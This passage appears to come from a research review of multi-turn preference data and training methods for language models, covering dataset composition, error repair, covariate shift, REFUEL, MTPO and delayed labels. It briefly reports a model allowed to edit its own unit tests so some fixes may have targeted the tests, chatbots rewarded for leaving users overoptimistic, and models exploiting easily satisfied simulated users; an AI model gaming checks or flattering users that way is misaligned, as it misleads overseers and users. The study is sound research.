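Djuhera, Ahmed and colleagues (2025), in *When Data Is the Algorithm*, examined UltraFeedback and four other open DPO datasets. They used a language model to label each comparison by task, difficulty, quality, language and safety. The labels did not include the number of turns, which is much easier to determine. Requests for information made up 49% of UltraFeedback. Editing, role play, brainstorming and planning, which people often do over several exchanges, each accounted for 2% to 6% across the general datasets. These shares hint at a shortage of extended conversations but do not measure it, because a user can ask for an edit in one message or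 spend ten on a factual question.

HelpSteer3-Preference is the main exception. It contains 40,476 human judgements, many with real users' messages in the history, and its licence lets anyone use it. Even if its contexts average only 2.25 turns, a far larger share of its data is multi-turn than in the Olmo 3 mixture. Ettinger and colleagues do not list it among their prompt sources.

The first premise therefore holds for Olmo 3, the most clearly documented open recipe, but not for all the data open developers could use. HelpSteer3-Preference has many multi-turn comparisons, while UltraFeedback and forum data have few. Even Olmo 3's 10,000 conversations are as many as the smallest set that helped in the experiments by Graf and colleagues.

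### Large developers' own data

Meta's figures contradict the premise. If each turn yielded one comparison, about 1.05 million of the comparisons for Llama 2 followed at least one earlier turn. That is roughly a hundred times the number of labelled multi-turn prompts in the Olmo 3 mixture. Meta also reports that it deliberately collected more multi-turn samples as the work went on.

The average number of turns varied across the weekly batches, starting at 4.4, falling to 3.6 in the eighth and ninth, and recovering to 4.3 in the fourteenth and last. The number of comparisons grew consistently, from 5,561 in the first batch to 249,356 in the last. The average example nearly doubled in length, from 547 to 1,008 tokens, but much of the increase came from longer replies rather than extra turns.

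Meta's training data also differed somewhat from the data it collected. To train Llama 2's helpfulness reward model, Meta combined its own helpfulness comparisons with samples from its safety data and the public datasets. Nearly nine in ten of the public comparisons were single-turn, so the mixture had a larger single-turn share than Meta's own data. For Llama 3, Meta discarded comparisons in which the annotator saw little difference between the replies, and used only the latest batches for DPO. The published averages don't show whether this removed more comparisons from early or late turns.

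The Llama 3 SFT data had longer conversations than the preference data, averaging 4.7 turns against 3.8 overall and 6.3 against 4.1 for general English. This is at most mild support for the hypothesis, because the overall difference is only about one turn and the methods of counting may differ. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* states that Meta curated the two kinds of data differently, and the SFT average may describe the context of each example rather than the length of each original dialogue.

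These figures are from 2023 and 2024, and they come from one company. By contrast, the helpfulness comparisons for DeepSeek's R1, released in 2025, were all single-turn. A developer's size and resources evidently don't determine how much multi-turn preference data it collects, and one that relies mostly on checkable answers may see less reason to pay annotators for long dialogues.

Outsiders can't test the premise for the best-known commercial models. Djuhera and colleagues point out that most frontier developers do not disclose their preference pairs, often for licensing or intellectual property reasons. Without the pairs, or at least a table like Meta's, outsiders can't calculate what share of comparisons include conversation history or how many reach the tenth turn.

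## How often the data show a mistake being repaired

A preference comparison can teach a model to fix an earlier answer only if the conversation history contains a wrong one. Even long conversations may lack one, because several steps in collecting and cleaning the data favour good replies and so tend to keep mistakes out of the histories. These steps are the main reason to believe the second premise, that few multi-turn comparisons show a mistake being repaired.

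Direct counts of repaired mistakes are scarce. Lambert notes that by 2026 nobody had released an open model together with all its human preference data and an account of how the developer collected them. Blank and colleagues came closest to a count when they searched OLMo 3's DPO data and found only 11 comparisons in which a user corrects a fact. However, those data are almost entirely single-turn, and a search for users' corrections would miss any repair that a model made unprompted.

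### Continuing from the better reply

Lambert writes that when labellers judge every reply, the conversation traditionally continues from the one they chose. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) describes how this worked at Anthropic. A paid worker wrote a message, saw two replies, picked the more helpful and honest one, and continued the conversation from it.

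Suppose in the painting job one reply gives 22.5 and the other 45, and the worker picks 45. The wrong figure, 22.5, stays in the data as a rejected reply at turn 1, and the model learns from it to avoid the mistake. But no later comparison starts from that reply, so the model can't learn from the data what to do after making the mistake. Preference pairs that developers build automatically have the same limitation. In mathematics, for example, a program can pair a correct answer with an incorrect one, so the mistake is in the rejected reply and the conversation history doesn't contain it.

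For 52,000 of Anthropic's approximately 118,000 helpfulness comparisons, a reward model selected the replies, usually from 16 samples, before workers saw them. Another 22,000 comparisons used replies from models already trained with RLHF. Anthropic's final reward model generally scored replies from both groups higher than those from the original model.

### How many mistakes survive

An invented example gives a sense of how much this selection removes. Suppose each reply is faulty with probability *p*, independently of the others. A labeller who sees one faulty reply and one sound one picks the sound one with probability *q*. The chosen reply is faulty if both replies are, or if only one is and the labeller picks it. This happens with probability

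$$f = p^2 + 2p(1-p)(1-q)$$

and a history of *n* turns contains at least one fault with probability 1 − (1 − *f*)^*n*. With *p* = 0.2, a perfect labeller leaves 0.2 × 0.2, or 4%, of the chosen replies faulty. A labeller who is right 70% of the time adds 0.32 × 0.3, which brings the share to 13.6%.

| Labeller | Chosen replies with a fault | Three-turn histories with a fault |
|---|---|---|
| None (no selection) | 20% | 49% |
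| Right 70% of the time | 13.6% | 36% |
| Perfect | 4% | 12% |

The top row roughly describes feedback from ordinary use. According to Lambert, people in that setting normally give a preference only on the final prompt, so each earlier reply is whatever the model wrote.

Anthropic's workers were probably nearer the middle row than the bottom one. Bai and colleagues found that the company's researchers agreed with the workers' choices only about 63% of the time, when chance agreement would be 50%. A labeller who was right 63% of the time would leave a fault in 40% of three-turn histories, though disagreement isn't the same as error. The written instructions asked workers to check facts, but Bai and colleagues expected little checking and found that workers often preferred replies with broken web links.

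If labellers can't see a fault, *q* is 0.5 and the formula gives *f* = *p*, so selection removes no faults. If the wrong answer is more attractive, *q* falls below 0.5 and selection adds faults. Anthropic's reward models scored a fluent but subtly wrong account of American presidential elections much higher than an honest admission of ignorance. The mistakes that survive selection are therefore likely to be plausible, such as a wall area that leaves out two walls. They are also the hardest to repair convincingly, because a labeller who missed the error in turn 1 may see the correction to four tins in turn 4 as an unexplained contradiction.

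The assumption of independence also makes selection look more effective than it is, because two replies to a hard question often go wrong together. In Meta's safety comparisons for Llama 2, both replies were unsafe in 35% of pairs, both were safe in 47%, and only the preferred reply was safe in 18%, so 44% of all replies were unsafe. If the replies had failed independently, both would have been unsafe in 19% of pairs. The replies were correlated even though they came from different versions of the model, but the figures exaggerate the correlation somewhat because Meta left out pairs in which the labeller preferred an unsafe reply to a safe one. Unsafe replies aren't the same as wrong ones, but factual errors probably cluster on hard questions too. If half the faults in the invented example came from questions that every reply gets wrong, even a perfect labeller would leave a fault in 30%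 of three-turn histories.

So a fair number of mistakes should survive in the histories, but a comparison can show a repair only if a candidate reply fixes one of them. Suppose each candidate at turn 4 has a 5% chance of repairing a mistake in the history, and that when only one candidate does so, the labeller prefers it 70% of the time. With mistakes in 36% of histories, the preferred reply contains a repair that the other lacks in 2.4% of comparisons. In another 1.0%, the labeller prefers the reply without the repair, which trains the model to leave mistakes uncorrected.

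Without any selection in earlier turns, the 2.4% would rise only to 3.2%. If candidate replies repaired the mistake in half of the faulty histories, it would rise to 12%. On these figures, the main bottleneck is the supply of repairs to choose from, and selection of earlier replies matters less. The shortage may also perpetuate itself. Lambert explains that developers try to collect comparisons on replies from the model they are training or from closely related models. If those models seldom repair their mistakes, labellers will see few repairs.

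### Conversations that deliberately get worse

In Anthropic's other dataset, workers tried to provoke harmful replies and continued each conversation from the *more* harmful of two. The dataset has about 44,000 comparisons, or 27% of Anthropic's total. Many of the conversation histories must contain bad replies, so this looks like just the sort of data that should be missing if the hypothesis is right.

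The models still learned little about recovery from the data. Bai and colleagues had hoped models would respond to harmful requests by explaining the problem and perhaps talking the user out of it. They concluded that, beyond the first turn, the models never learned what such a sophisticated response looked like, because the data showed only what to avoid. Earlier in the project, many models gave the same exaggerated response to any remotely sensitive question, for example recommending therapy to users who expressed slight displeasure.

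Bai and colleagues recommend that other researchers ask workers to choose the reply that moves the conversation in a better direction. This should produce better examples of how to handle a harmful request. It would also remove many of the bad replies from later conversation histories, leaving fewer chances to show a recovery.

Even Anthropic's helpfulness data could contain mistakes. Anthropic asked workers to click near the middle of the preference scale when both replies had serious problems, and it discarded comparisons with the weakest preference. This could remove the comparison at the turn where both replies failed, but the worker still had to continue from one of them, so the failure could appear in the history of the next comparison.

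### Edits, filters and apologies

Some developers let labellers correct replies as well as choose between them. Late in its project, Anthropic let some workers edit one of the two replies, then stored the edited version as preferred and the original as rejected. Bai and colleagues estimate that this affected under 10% of the final batch, or fewer than about 2,200 comparisons.

For Llama 3, Meta made editing a regular step after annotators chose a reply. They could rewrite the reply themselves or have the model revise it using their feedback. Some of Meta's comparisons therefore rank three replies, with the edited one first, the chosen one second and the rejected one last.

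Data like these contain both a mistake and its correction, but as alternative replies to the same prompt. If the annotator in the painting job changed 22.5 to 45 at turn 1, the model would learn to prefer 45 as an answer to the original question, but not to go back and correct a wrong answer three turns later. Having the model revise its answer after feedback is closer to a real recovery, but a ranking of three replies to the same prompt omits the exchange that produced the revision. If the conversation then continues from the edited reply, the mistake is also missing from the conversation history in later turns.

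Filters can remove mistakes too, although for Llama 3 Meta applied them mostly to the SFT data. For each prompt, Meta typically sampled 10 to 30 replies and used a reward model to pick the best. It also had earlier versions of Llama 3 grade coding examples for correctness and style, and kept only those with full marks. This initially made the model worse on some benchmarks, because the filter removed a disproportionate number of difficult problems. Meta then revised some of the hardest examples until they passed. Difficult problems are where a model is most likely to go wrong, so a strict filter like this probably removes the chance to show repairs along with the mistakes.

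The filter on Llama 3's preference data, which removed pairs of similar quality, could instead have raised the share of repairs. If both candidates at turn 4 list two tins, Meta would probably drop the pair. If one candidate goes back and corrects the wall area, an annotator who notices would probably express a strong preference, and the pair would stay.

Meta also found that its early training data overused apologetic phrases such as "I'm sorry" and "I apologize", and it balanced the proportion of examples that contained them. Since an admission of error often begins with an apology, this may have removed some repairs. But refusals and expressions of sympathy begin the same way, and an apology may come with no correction, as Lee's tests of OLMo-2 7B showed. Meta's finding therefore shows that apologies were common in its early data, but not how many of them came with a corrected answer.

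### Counting correction words

Tsui took a more direct approach. In eight post-training datasets, he counted seven expressions that often introduce a correction: "Wait", "But", "However", "No", "Hold on", "Alternatively" and "Hmm". Reasoning models wrote the examples in Mixture-of-Thoughts and OpenThoughts3.

| Dataset | Median per example | 90th percentile | 99th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAssistant | 0 | 1 | 2 |
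| OpenHermes 2.5 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Infinity-Instruct-7M | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| UltraFeedback | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Tülu 3 SFT mixture for OLMo 2 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| s1K-1.1 | 0 | 3 | 9 |
| Mixture-of-Thoughts | 30 | 147 | 273 |
| OpenThoughts3-1.2M | 170 | 253 | 326 |

Length explains only part of the gap. Lambert gives totals of about 500 million tokens for Tülu 3 and about 10 billion for OpenThoughts3, and each set has over a million examples. An average example is therefore around 500 tokens long in Tülu 3 and around 8,000 in OpenThoughts3. OpenThoughts3 has 170 correction words per example, or about 20 per thousand tokens. At that density, a 500-token reply would contain about ten, but the median in the Tülu 3 mixture is zero.

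The median can also be zero when many examples contain the words. In the Tülu 3 mixture, the 75th percentile is zero and the 90th is one, so between 10% and 25% of the examples contain at least one of the words. In a set of roughly a million examples, that is 100,000 or more.

Tsui's counts of seven correction words don't show how many repairs the data contain. "However, a second coat will need more paint" would be counted, though it corrects nothing. The list would miss "The earlier figure covered only half the walls, so the total is 45", which is a clear repair. It would also miss phrases such as "There is a mistake", which introduce corrections in the training data described in *Reinforcing Step-level Reasoning for Effective Self-Correction in LLMs* (2026). The counts are better evidence about the style of reasoning models, which tend to interrupt themselves, than about a model that revises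 an old answer in a later turn.

The counts are also only indirect evidence about preference data, because most of the eight datasets are SFT sets. UltraFeedback consists of preference judgements, but it seems to be mainly single-turn, so it has little room for repairs in a later turn. Separate counts for preferred and rejected replies would also be needed to tell whether its judgements favour correction words. If these words were twice as common in rejected replies, preference tuning would discourage them, but a combined median of zero would not show this.

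### Correction words without corrections

Reasoning models can write words such as "wait", "hmm" or "actually" when nothing is wrong. In *Inherited, Not Invented*, Kou, Hou and colleagues (2026) describe a solution by OLMo-3 that contains "wait" 36 times, including in the remark "Wait, 2 is 2/1." They also gave models the beginning of a mathematical solution, either correct or with one planted arithmetic error, and recorded whether the model wrote such a word within its next two sentences. After reinforcement learning on checkable answers, these words in OLMo-3's replies became a more sensitive sign of a planted error, but the model also wrote them more readily.

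Using a language model to label corrections in the replies may not solve this. Kou and colleagues used both automated judges and human annotators, and found that the judges' labels could show the opposite trends from the human labels.

A model can also do well on mathematics without writing "wait". Kou and colleagues examined 18 models that had gone straight from pretraining to reinforcement learning and whose base versions hardly ever used the word. Their median accuracy gain on a set of 500 mathematics problems was 42.9 percentage points, but 17 of the 18 still almost never wrote "wait". By contrast, 13 of 14 models began to use it after SFT on reasoning traces, which are worked solutions that include the model's chain of thought. OLMo-3 began using it earlier, in a stage between pretraining and SFT whose data included such traces, and its use rose during that stage from 0.04 to 4.03 times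 per thousand tokens.

R1-Zero's use of "wait" jumped during reinforcement learning, but these results suggest the word may have come from its pretraining text. For the second premise, this means that a model may have learned the language of correction in pretraining, which a survey of its preference data would not cover.

Training a model on the language of self-correction doesn't guarantee better answers either. In *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models* (2026), the researchers had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write replies that start off-topic, admit the error with a phrase such as "Wait, that's not right", and then answer properly. They mixed these with ordinary replies, in proportions from 10% to 90%, and fine-tuned a separate copy of Llama-3.1-8B on each mixture. They then tested each copy by altering its internal activations to push its replies off course. The more self-correction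 examples a copy had seen, the more often it stopped and tried again, but the second attempt was no more likely to be an improvement.

### Repairs put in on purpose

Llama 3's SFT data contain the best evidence against a general shortage of examples in which a mistake is repaired. Meta found that training its largest model on that model's own answers didn't help and could make it worse, so it looked for an outside way to check which answers were right, and for programming it could run the code.

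Meta had the model write a solution to each problem, along with unit tests (short programs that check whether the code gives the expected results). It then ran the tests and automatic checks for errors in the code. If a solution failed, the model received the original problem, its faulty code and the error messages, and tried again. Meta kept only the dialogues whose final solution passed every check, about a million in all. About 20% of the solutions were wrong at first and then fixed. If that share holds for the dialogues Meta kept, they contain around 200,000 repairs, nearly forty times the 5,306 examples that Tsui used to reduce one model's blind spot.

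The mistakes in these dialogues are the model's own, and each one is still in the history when the model fixes it. Most of the selection described above would have removed these mistakes. But the model can see from the failed check that something is wrong, and often roughly where, so the dialogues resemble a user's objection at turn 2 more than an unprompted correction at turn 4. They also don't teach the model to stand by a right answer after an unjustified complaint, except perhaps when the test is wrong. Meta allowed the model to change its unit tests as well as its code, so some of the repairs may have been to the tests.

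All of this is SFT data, so Llama 3's preference comparisons could still contain very few repairs. The second premise is still plausible for preference data, though nobody has confirmed it with a proper count. It is false for Llama 3's post-training data as a whole, at least for code.

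## Why good replies to single turns may not add up to a good conversation

A preference dataset could prepare a model poorly for the later turns of its own conversations even if it contained many long conversations and a fair number of recoveries from errors. The earlier replies in the data often come from another model or an older version, so the model trains on histories it might never produce. Labellers also judge each reply before anyone knows how it will affect the rest of the conversation. If either problem does much harm, the fourth premise needs rewording, because adding more conversations of the same kind would not fix it.

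### How a conversation becomes one prompt and one reply

Gao, Zhan and colleagues (2024), in *Regressing the Relative Future*, describe how developers usually fit a conversation of *H* turns into the single prompt and pair of replies that DPO expects. If *x_h* is the user's message at turn *h* and *y_h* is the model's reply, everything up to the last user message becomes the prompt *x*:

$$x = (x_1,\, y_1,\, x_2,\, y_2,\, \ldots,\, x_{H-1},\, y_{H-1},\, x_H)$$

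Training then compares two versions of the last reply, *y_H*, and treats the earlier ones as text to read.

Splitting a dialogue by turn, as Meta did for Llama 3, gives every reply its own comparison, but it doesn't change where the histories come from. Suppose a more careful model wrote the stored conversation and gave 45 square metres at turn 1. The model in training might learn to write an excellent list of four tins after that history. In use, the history contains its own replies, so if it gives 22.5 at turn 1, it has to continue from a history unlike any in its training data. Statisticians call this difference between training inputs and inputs in use covariate shift.

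Gao and colleagues think this single-turn treatment is the root cause of poor planning in long conversations, so they blame the algorithm more than the data mixture. How much the conversation histories in the training data differ from the model's own depends on the developer. They should be fairly similar when the comparisons come from the model in training or closely related models. The difference is probably larger for open recipes like Olmo 3's, where some of the multi-turn prompts have invented earlier turns.

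### How errors can compound

The worry comes from imitation learning, in which a program learns to copy an expert, for example by watching someone steer a car. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, consider a learner that errs with probability *ε* in the situations the expert encountered. Over *T* steps, the learner can make as many as *T*²*ε* mistakes, compared with *Tε* if it only ever faced those situations. Once the car drifts towards the verge, the learner has a view of the road that the careful expert never had, so it is more likely to err again. The total can grow with the square of *T* because there are *T* chances to make the first mistake, and each can lead to up to *T* mistakes.

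An invented conversation gives a sense of the size. Suppose a model makes an error with probability *p* at each turn while the history is sound, and with probability *q* once the history contains an error. The expected number of errors in *T* turns is

$$E = \sum_{t=1}^{T}\Big[\,p\,(1-p)^{t-1} + q\,\big(1-(1-p)^{t-1}\big)\Big]$$

The factor (1 − *p*)^(*t*−1) is the chance that the model has made no errors before turn *t*. If *p* = 5% and the model recovers fully from each error, its error rate stays at 5% and it averages 10 × 0.05 = 0.5 errors in ten turns. If the first error raises the rate on later turns to 50%, the average is about 1.4.

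| Turns | Later error rate stays at 5% | Rises to 50% | Rises to 100% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.7 |
| 10 | 0.5 | 1.4 | 2.4 |
| 20 | 1.0 | 4.2 | 7.8 |

Doubling the conversation from 10 to 20 turns doubles the errors in the first column and triples them in the second. Even the values in the last column are well below *T*²*ε*, which is 5 for 10 turns. The 50% is an assumption, and only tests on real models can show how much an earlier error raises the rate of later errors.

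After a sound history, the models in all three columns have the same 5% error rate, so a developer who tested them only on such histories would see no difference between them. Each would also complete about 60% of ten-turn conversations without an error. In the other 40%, the user would see an average of about 1.2 errors per conversation from the model that recovers and 3.5 from the model whose error rate rises to 50%.

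Ross and colleagues propose a remedy called DAgger (dataset aggregation). The learner first learns to copy the expert's demonstrations. It then acts on its own, the expert states what to do in each situation the learner reaches, and the learner retrains on the combined old and new data. After several rounds, the data include situations caused by the learner's own mistakes. In tests on a racing game and Super Mario Bros., DAgger did better than earlier methods.

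The number of mistakes can then grow in proportion to *T*, if mistakes are recoverable. Ross and colleagues bound the total extra loss at roughly *uTε*, where *u* is the extra loss from one wrong step if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. In the painting job, *u* is small at turn 2 because an expert could correct the wall area in a sentence. It is larger once the user has bought two tins and painted half the room.

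This approach helps little if mistakes can't be undone. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) proves that in the worst case no algorithm avoids quadratic growth in error, even one that can question the expert during learning. Mistakes in conversation are probably easier to correct than in that worst case. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (2024) notes that experiments favouring DAgger usually don't separate its effect from that of the loss function, so some of its advantage may be unrelated to the length of the task.

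A bound specific to dialogue appeared in 2026. Wang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *From Static Context to Calibrated Interactive RL*, work out the most by which the trained model's results could differ from those of the model that wrote the stored conversations:

$$\text{gap}\;\le\;R\,\big[\,H\,d_1 + (H-1)\,d_2 + \cdots + 2\,d_{H-1} + d_H\,\big]$$

The gap is the difference between the two models' expected total rewards over a conversation of *H* turns. *R* is the largest possible reward for one turn, and *d_h* measures how much the two models' replies differ at turn *h*. In a ten-turn conversation, a difference in the first reply has a weight of ten and a difference in the last reply has a weight of one. The formula gives only an upper limit on the gap, and that limit shrinks when the two models are similar. The usual penalty for drifting from the SFT version tends to keep them that way.

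Wang, Yuan and colleagues illustrate the bound with a maths tutor that makes a small logical error at turn 1. The student objects or gets confused, and the tutor makes further errors because it has trained only on perfect histories. The example is too pessimistic about human preference data, because labellers miss many mistakes, which stay in the histories. Those mistakes may still differ from the ones the trained model makes.

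### Training on the model's own conversations

Gao and colleagues developed REFUEL ("regressing the relative future"), a method that deals with covariate shift by having the model generate new conversations for each round of training. The model talks to a simulated user until the conversation ends. The algorithm then goes back to a random turn, has the model write a different reply, and lets the conversation run to the end again. A reward model scores both complete conversations.

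Suppose REFUEL goes back to turn 1 of the painting job. In one version the model gives a wall area of 22.5 and ends with two tins, and in the other it gives 45 and ends with four. REFUEL attributes the difference between the final scores to the two replies at turn 1, so the wall area is judged by its effect on the shopping list. If REFUEL goes back to turn 4 instead, the history already contains the model's own 22.5, and a reply that repairs the mistake can be compared with one that doesn't. Such comparisons seem to be scarce in ordinary preference data. REFUEL can produce them only if the model sometimes attempts a repair, and they help only if the reward model scores the repair higher.

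In round *t*, REFUEL chooses the new model *π* to minimise the average of

$$\left[\frac{1}{\eta}\left(\ln\frac{\pi(y\mid s)}{\pi_t(y\mid s)} - \ln\frac{\pi(y'\mid s)}{\pi_t(y'\mid s)}\right) - \big(r(c) - r(c')\big)\right]^2$$

Here *s* is the history up to the chosen turn, *y* and *y′* are the two replies, *c* and *c′* are the complete conversations that follow from them, and *r* is the reward model's score. *π_t* is the model at the start of the round, and *η* controls how far one round can change it. If the conversations score 0.8 and 0.3 and *η* is 1, the target difference is 0.5, which means the target is to multiply the odds of the first reply over the second by e^0.5, or about 1.65. One pair of conversations gives a noisy estimate of which reply is better, but the noise averages out over many pairs.

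Gao and colleagues trained Llama 3 8B for two rounds on conversations of up to five turns, with Llama 3.1 70B simulating the user. They had GPT-4 compare each trained model's conversations with the original model's on 500 test prompts. Several of the alternatives to REFUEL used REBEL, the single-turn regression method it derives from. The figures are the percentages of these comparisons that each trained model won.

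| Model or method | Source of histories | Turn 1 | Turn 3 | Turn 5 | Average of five turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| REBEL, last reply only | Stored | 60.0 | 51.6 | 48.4 | 51.5 |
| REBEL, last reply only | Own | 55.2 | 54.2 | 57.8 | 54.2 |
| REBEL, any turn | Stored | 58.3 | 53.8 | 54.6 | 54.2 |
| REFUEL, second round | Own | 55.2 | 58.8 | 58.6 | 56.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | – | 57.8 | 52.4 | 54.0 | 55.4 |
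| Llama 3.1 70B | – | 70.4 | 61.0 | 55.4 | 61.2 |

The first two rows are the best test of covariate shift, because both versions train only the last reply and sample it from the current model. Replacing the stored histories with the model's own raised the average win rate by 2.7 points for REBEL, 2.0 for DPO and 3.7 for RLOO, another training algorithm. With 500 prompts, each win rate at a single turn has a margin of error of about four points, so the agreement between the three algorithms is more persuasive than any single difference. Training any turn for its effect on the rest of the conversation, while keeping the stored histories, helped REBEL just as much.

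REFUEL combines both changes and did best among the trained models from turn 3 onwards. It beat the much larger Llama 3.1 70B at turns 4 and 5, although the larger model did much better on average. Llama 3.1 8B, a later release of the model that Gao and colleagues started from, almost matched REFUEL's average. The test favoured REFUEL somewhat, since the same simulated user appeared in training and testing.

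In a second experiment, the user's messages came from existing datasets, so the user no longer reacted to what the model wrote. Using the model's own histories added only 0.5 points for RLOO and 0.6 for REBEL on Anthropic's dialogues, but 3.0 points for both on UltraInteract, a set of reasoning tasks. These gains may understate the problem, because a user with fixed questions can't object to a wrong answer or act on it.

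The worst result came from training models on any turn of the stored UltraInteract conversations for its long-term effect. These models won only 33% to 34% of comparisons, so they were much worse than the model before training. The same method worked reasonably well on Anthropic's dialogues. Training a model on more turns can therefore make it worse when the conversation histories are not its own, but this doesn't always happen.

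### Judging a reply before its consequences are known

To a labeller who hasn't checked the arithmetic, a reply that goes back to the wall area looks like a digression compared with one that neatly lists two tins of paint. Its advantage would be obvious a day later, when the user who followed the list has run out of paint and the user who got the corrected area has finished the room.

Clarifying questions are at a disadvantage when replies are judged one turn at a time. In *Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions*, Zhang, Knox and Choi (2024) point out that labellers usually see only the conversation so far, so they may prefer a complete answer that guesses what the user meant over a question that would clarify it. They suspect this is why chat models seldom ask.

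Their alternative is to give the label one exchange later. The model proposes several clarifying questions and one direct answer to an ambiguous request. Simulated users, each with a different meaning in mind, respond to each question, and the model then answers each user. A clarifying question *q* gets the score

$$\text{score}(q) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} \mathrm{EM}(\hat{y}_i, y_i)$$

where *k* is the number of users, *y_i* is the answer user *i* wanted, *ŷ_i* is the answer the model gives that user after the exchange, and EM is 1 if the two match exactly and 0 otherwise. If three users want three different answers, a correct direct answer can satisfy only one of them and scores 1/3. A question that leads to the right answer for two of them scores 2/3 and becomes the preferred reply. In a tie the direct answer wins, which discourages needless questions.

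Zhang and colleagues used SFT to teach three small models to ask clarifying questions, then applied DPO to pairs of questions those models had written. They used the same pairs each time and changed only the preference labels. The single-turn labels came from Starling, a reward model trained on more than 3.8 million single-turn preferences. The scores below are F1 on 1,960 test questions, which measures how well the model's answers match the set of answers users wanted.

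| Training | Llama 2 7B | Llama 3 8B | Gemma 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT only | 25.9 | 31.5 | 28.8 |
| DPO, single-turn labels | 28.3 | 30.9 | 29.5 |
| DPO, labels after the next exchange | 32.8 | 36.5 | 33.9 |

Because the replies were the same, a shortage of good clarifying questions can't explain the gap of about five points between the last two rows. This is good evidence that labels can be at fault even when the data contain suitable replies. But the later labels were also based on the correct answers, which the reward model didn't have, so the extra exchange may not explain the whole gap. The gains were just as large on unambiguous questions. Zhang and colleagues take this to mean that clarifying questions can help a model find the right answer in general.

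Deciding when to ask a clarifying question was harder. A Llama 2 model that chose whether to ask or answer scored 24.3, compared with 32.8 when it always asked. In 53.7% of cases, its choices agreed with human judgements of which questions were ambiguous. Choosing at random, while asking equally often, would have agreed in 52.1%.

Delaying the preference label should help a model learn both to prevent misreadings by asking clarifying questions and to correct them afterwards. If the simulated user in the painting job reported back after using the paint, the reply that reopened the question of wall area would have a clear advantage. *RLHS* (2025) delays feedback similarly. A simulated user acts on a chatbot's advice, for instance by buying a product, and a language model simulates the outcome before anyone rates the conversation. The paper argues that ratings based on immediate satisfaction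 can reward a chatbot for making users too optimistic about what they are buying.

### Comparing whole conversations

Shani, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-turn Reinforcement Learning from Preference Human Feedback*, ask for one preference between two complete conversations. They argue that labels for single turns can mislead because the value of a reply depends on what comes later. For example, a seller who names a very high price may seem to have made a mistake until the buyer agrees to a higher price than the seller could otherwise have got.

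Their method, multi-turn preference optimization (MTPO), looks for a model whose conversations hold up against those of any rival:

$$\pi^{*} \in \arg\max_{\pi}\,\min_{\pi'}\;\mathcal{P}(\pi \succ \pi')$$

*P*(*π* ≻ *π′*) is the probability that a judge prefers a conversation by *π* to one by *π′*. The solution is a Nash equilibrium, which here means a model that no other model can beat more than half the time. This avoids having to give each conversation a fixed score, which would be impossible if judges preferred A to B, B to C and C to A. During training the model competes with itself, and each round updates the probability of reply *y* after history *x* as follows:

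$$\pi_{t+1}(y\mid x)\;\propto\;\mu(y\mid x)^{\alpha\eta}\;\pi_t(y\mid x)^{1-\alpha\eta}\;e^{\,\eta\,Q(x,y)}$$

*μ* is the model before this training, *α* sets how strongly the update pulls the model back towards *μ*, and *η* is the step size. *Q*(*x*, *y*) is the estimated probability that the whole conversation wins if the model gives reply *y* now and continues as usual, minus a penalty for drifting from *μ*. The update can therefore make a reply at turn 1 more likely because of what it leads to at turn 10.

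Shani and colleagues tested this on conversations in which a teacher has to find out how a student likes to learn, such as through discussion. Gemini Ultra, a large Google model, wrote the original conversations and supplied the preferences. Two much smaller language models played the teacher and the student.

Gemini then judged the trained teachers' conversations. With a 3-billion-parameter model, it preferred RLHF on whole conversations to RLHF on single turns 82% of the time, and a variant of MTPO to single-turn RLHF 95% of the time. With a 770-million-parameter model, the figures were 55% and 72% respectively. In a separate car-selling game, MTPO used only preferences between conversations and achieved an average sale price of 58.6 on the game's scale, compared with 58.4 for reinforcement learning on the price itself. Judgements of whole conversations can evidently carry a lot of information,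 at least when the models are small and the goal is clear.

One comparison is evidence against the idea that labelling replies after the conversation ends is enough. Shani and colleagues took two replies to the same turn, let both conversations run to the end, and labelled the replies by which conversation turned out better. A teacher trained with RLHF on these labels won only 48.5% of comparisons against one whose labels came from predicting each reply's effect, so seeing the outcome gave no advantage. RLHF on whole conversations, however, beat the outcome-based version 59% of the time. Shani and colleagues suggest that the outcome-based estimates became biased as the model changed during training, because they described how conversations went with the old model.

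This differs from the result for clarifying questions, perhaps because a factual answer is right or wrong regardless of how the model later changes. The histories, labels and number of conversations in preference data are therefore hard to treat separately. If a developer doubled the number of multi-turn comparisons but kept old histories and turn-by-turn labels, the gain might be small. It need not be zero, since Graf and colleagues saw an improvement from adding a small share of synthetic conversations.

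### Later work on simulated users, stored data and logs

REFUEL and MTPO both train against a simulated user, which work from 2025 and 2026 treats as a major weakness. *DIAL* (2025) notes that multi-turn training methods depend heavily on how realistic the simulator is. Wang, Yuan and colleagues found that ordinary simulators, language models instructed to act as users, often accepted wrong answers or gave away the right one too early. If a simulated user thanked the model for the list of two tins, the model would learn that two tins are enough. The group's theory gives simulator errors the same weights as differences between models, so an unrealistic response matters most early in the conversation.

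They therefore trained the simulator on the users' side of real conversations before training the dialogue model against it. They report that models trained on their own conversations did better than models trained on stored ones, which supports the 2024 findings on covariate shift. They also report that the more realistic simulator brought further gains. This is a reason for caution about the 2024 findings, since a model can do well by exploiting how easily a simulated user is satisfied.

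Training may not need new conversations in every round. Mu, Lin and colleagues (2026) generate conversations once with a fixed model, then fine-tune on them, giving more weight to those that turned out well. They report in *DRIFT* that this matches or exceeds multi-turn reinforcement learning with much less compute. If this holds up, a developer could get most of the benefit from a stored dataset, as long as a suitable model generated it and the weights reflect how each conversation ended.

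Developers could train on conversations with real users instead of simulated ones if they can wait to collect them. In *Iterative Policy Optimization*, Jiang, Samanta and colleagues (2025) propose releasing a model, logging its conversations for days or weeks, and recording whether each one achieved its goal. A second model learns from the logs to predict the eventual outcome from the history and the next reply. Ordinary single-turn reinforcement learning then uses that prediction as its reward, and the improved model is released to collect the next batch of conversations. In six negotiation games with language models on both sides, the method outperformed single-turn and multi-turn alternatives.

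An algorithm that optimises one reply at a time can still improve the whole conversation if each reply's score includes its likely consequences. Jiang and colleagues prove this for the ideal case in which the predictions of those consequences are exact.
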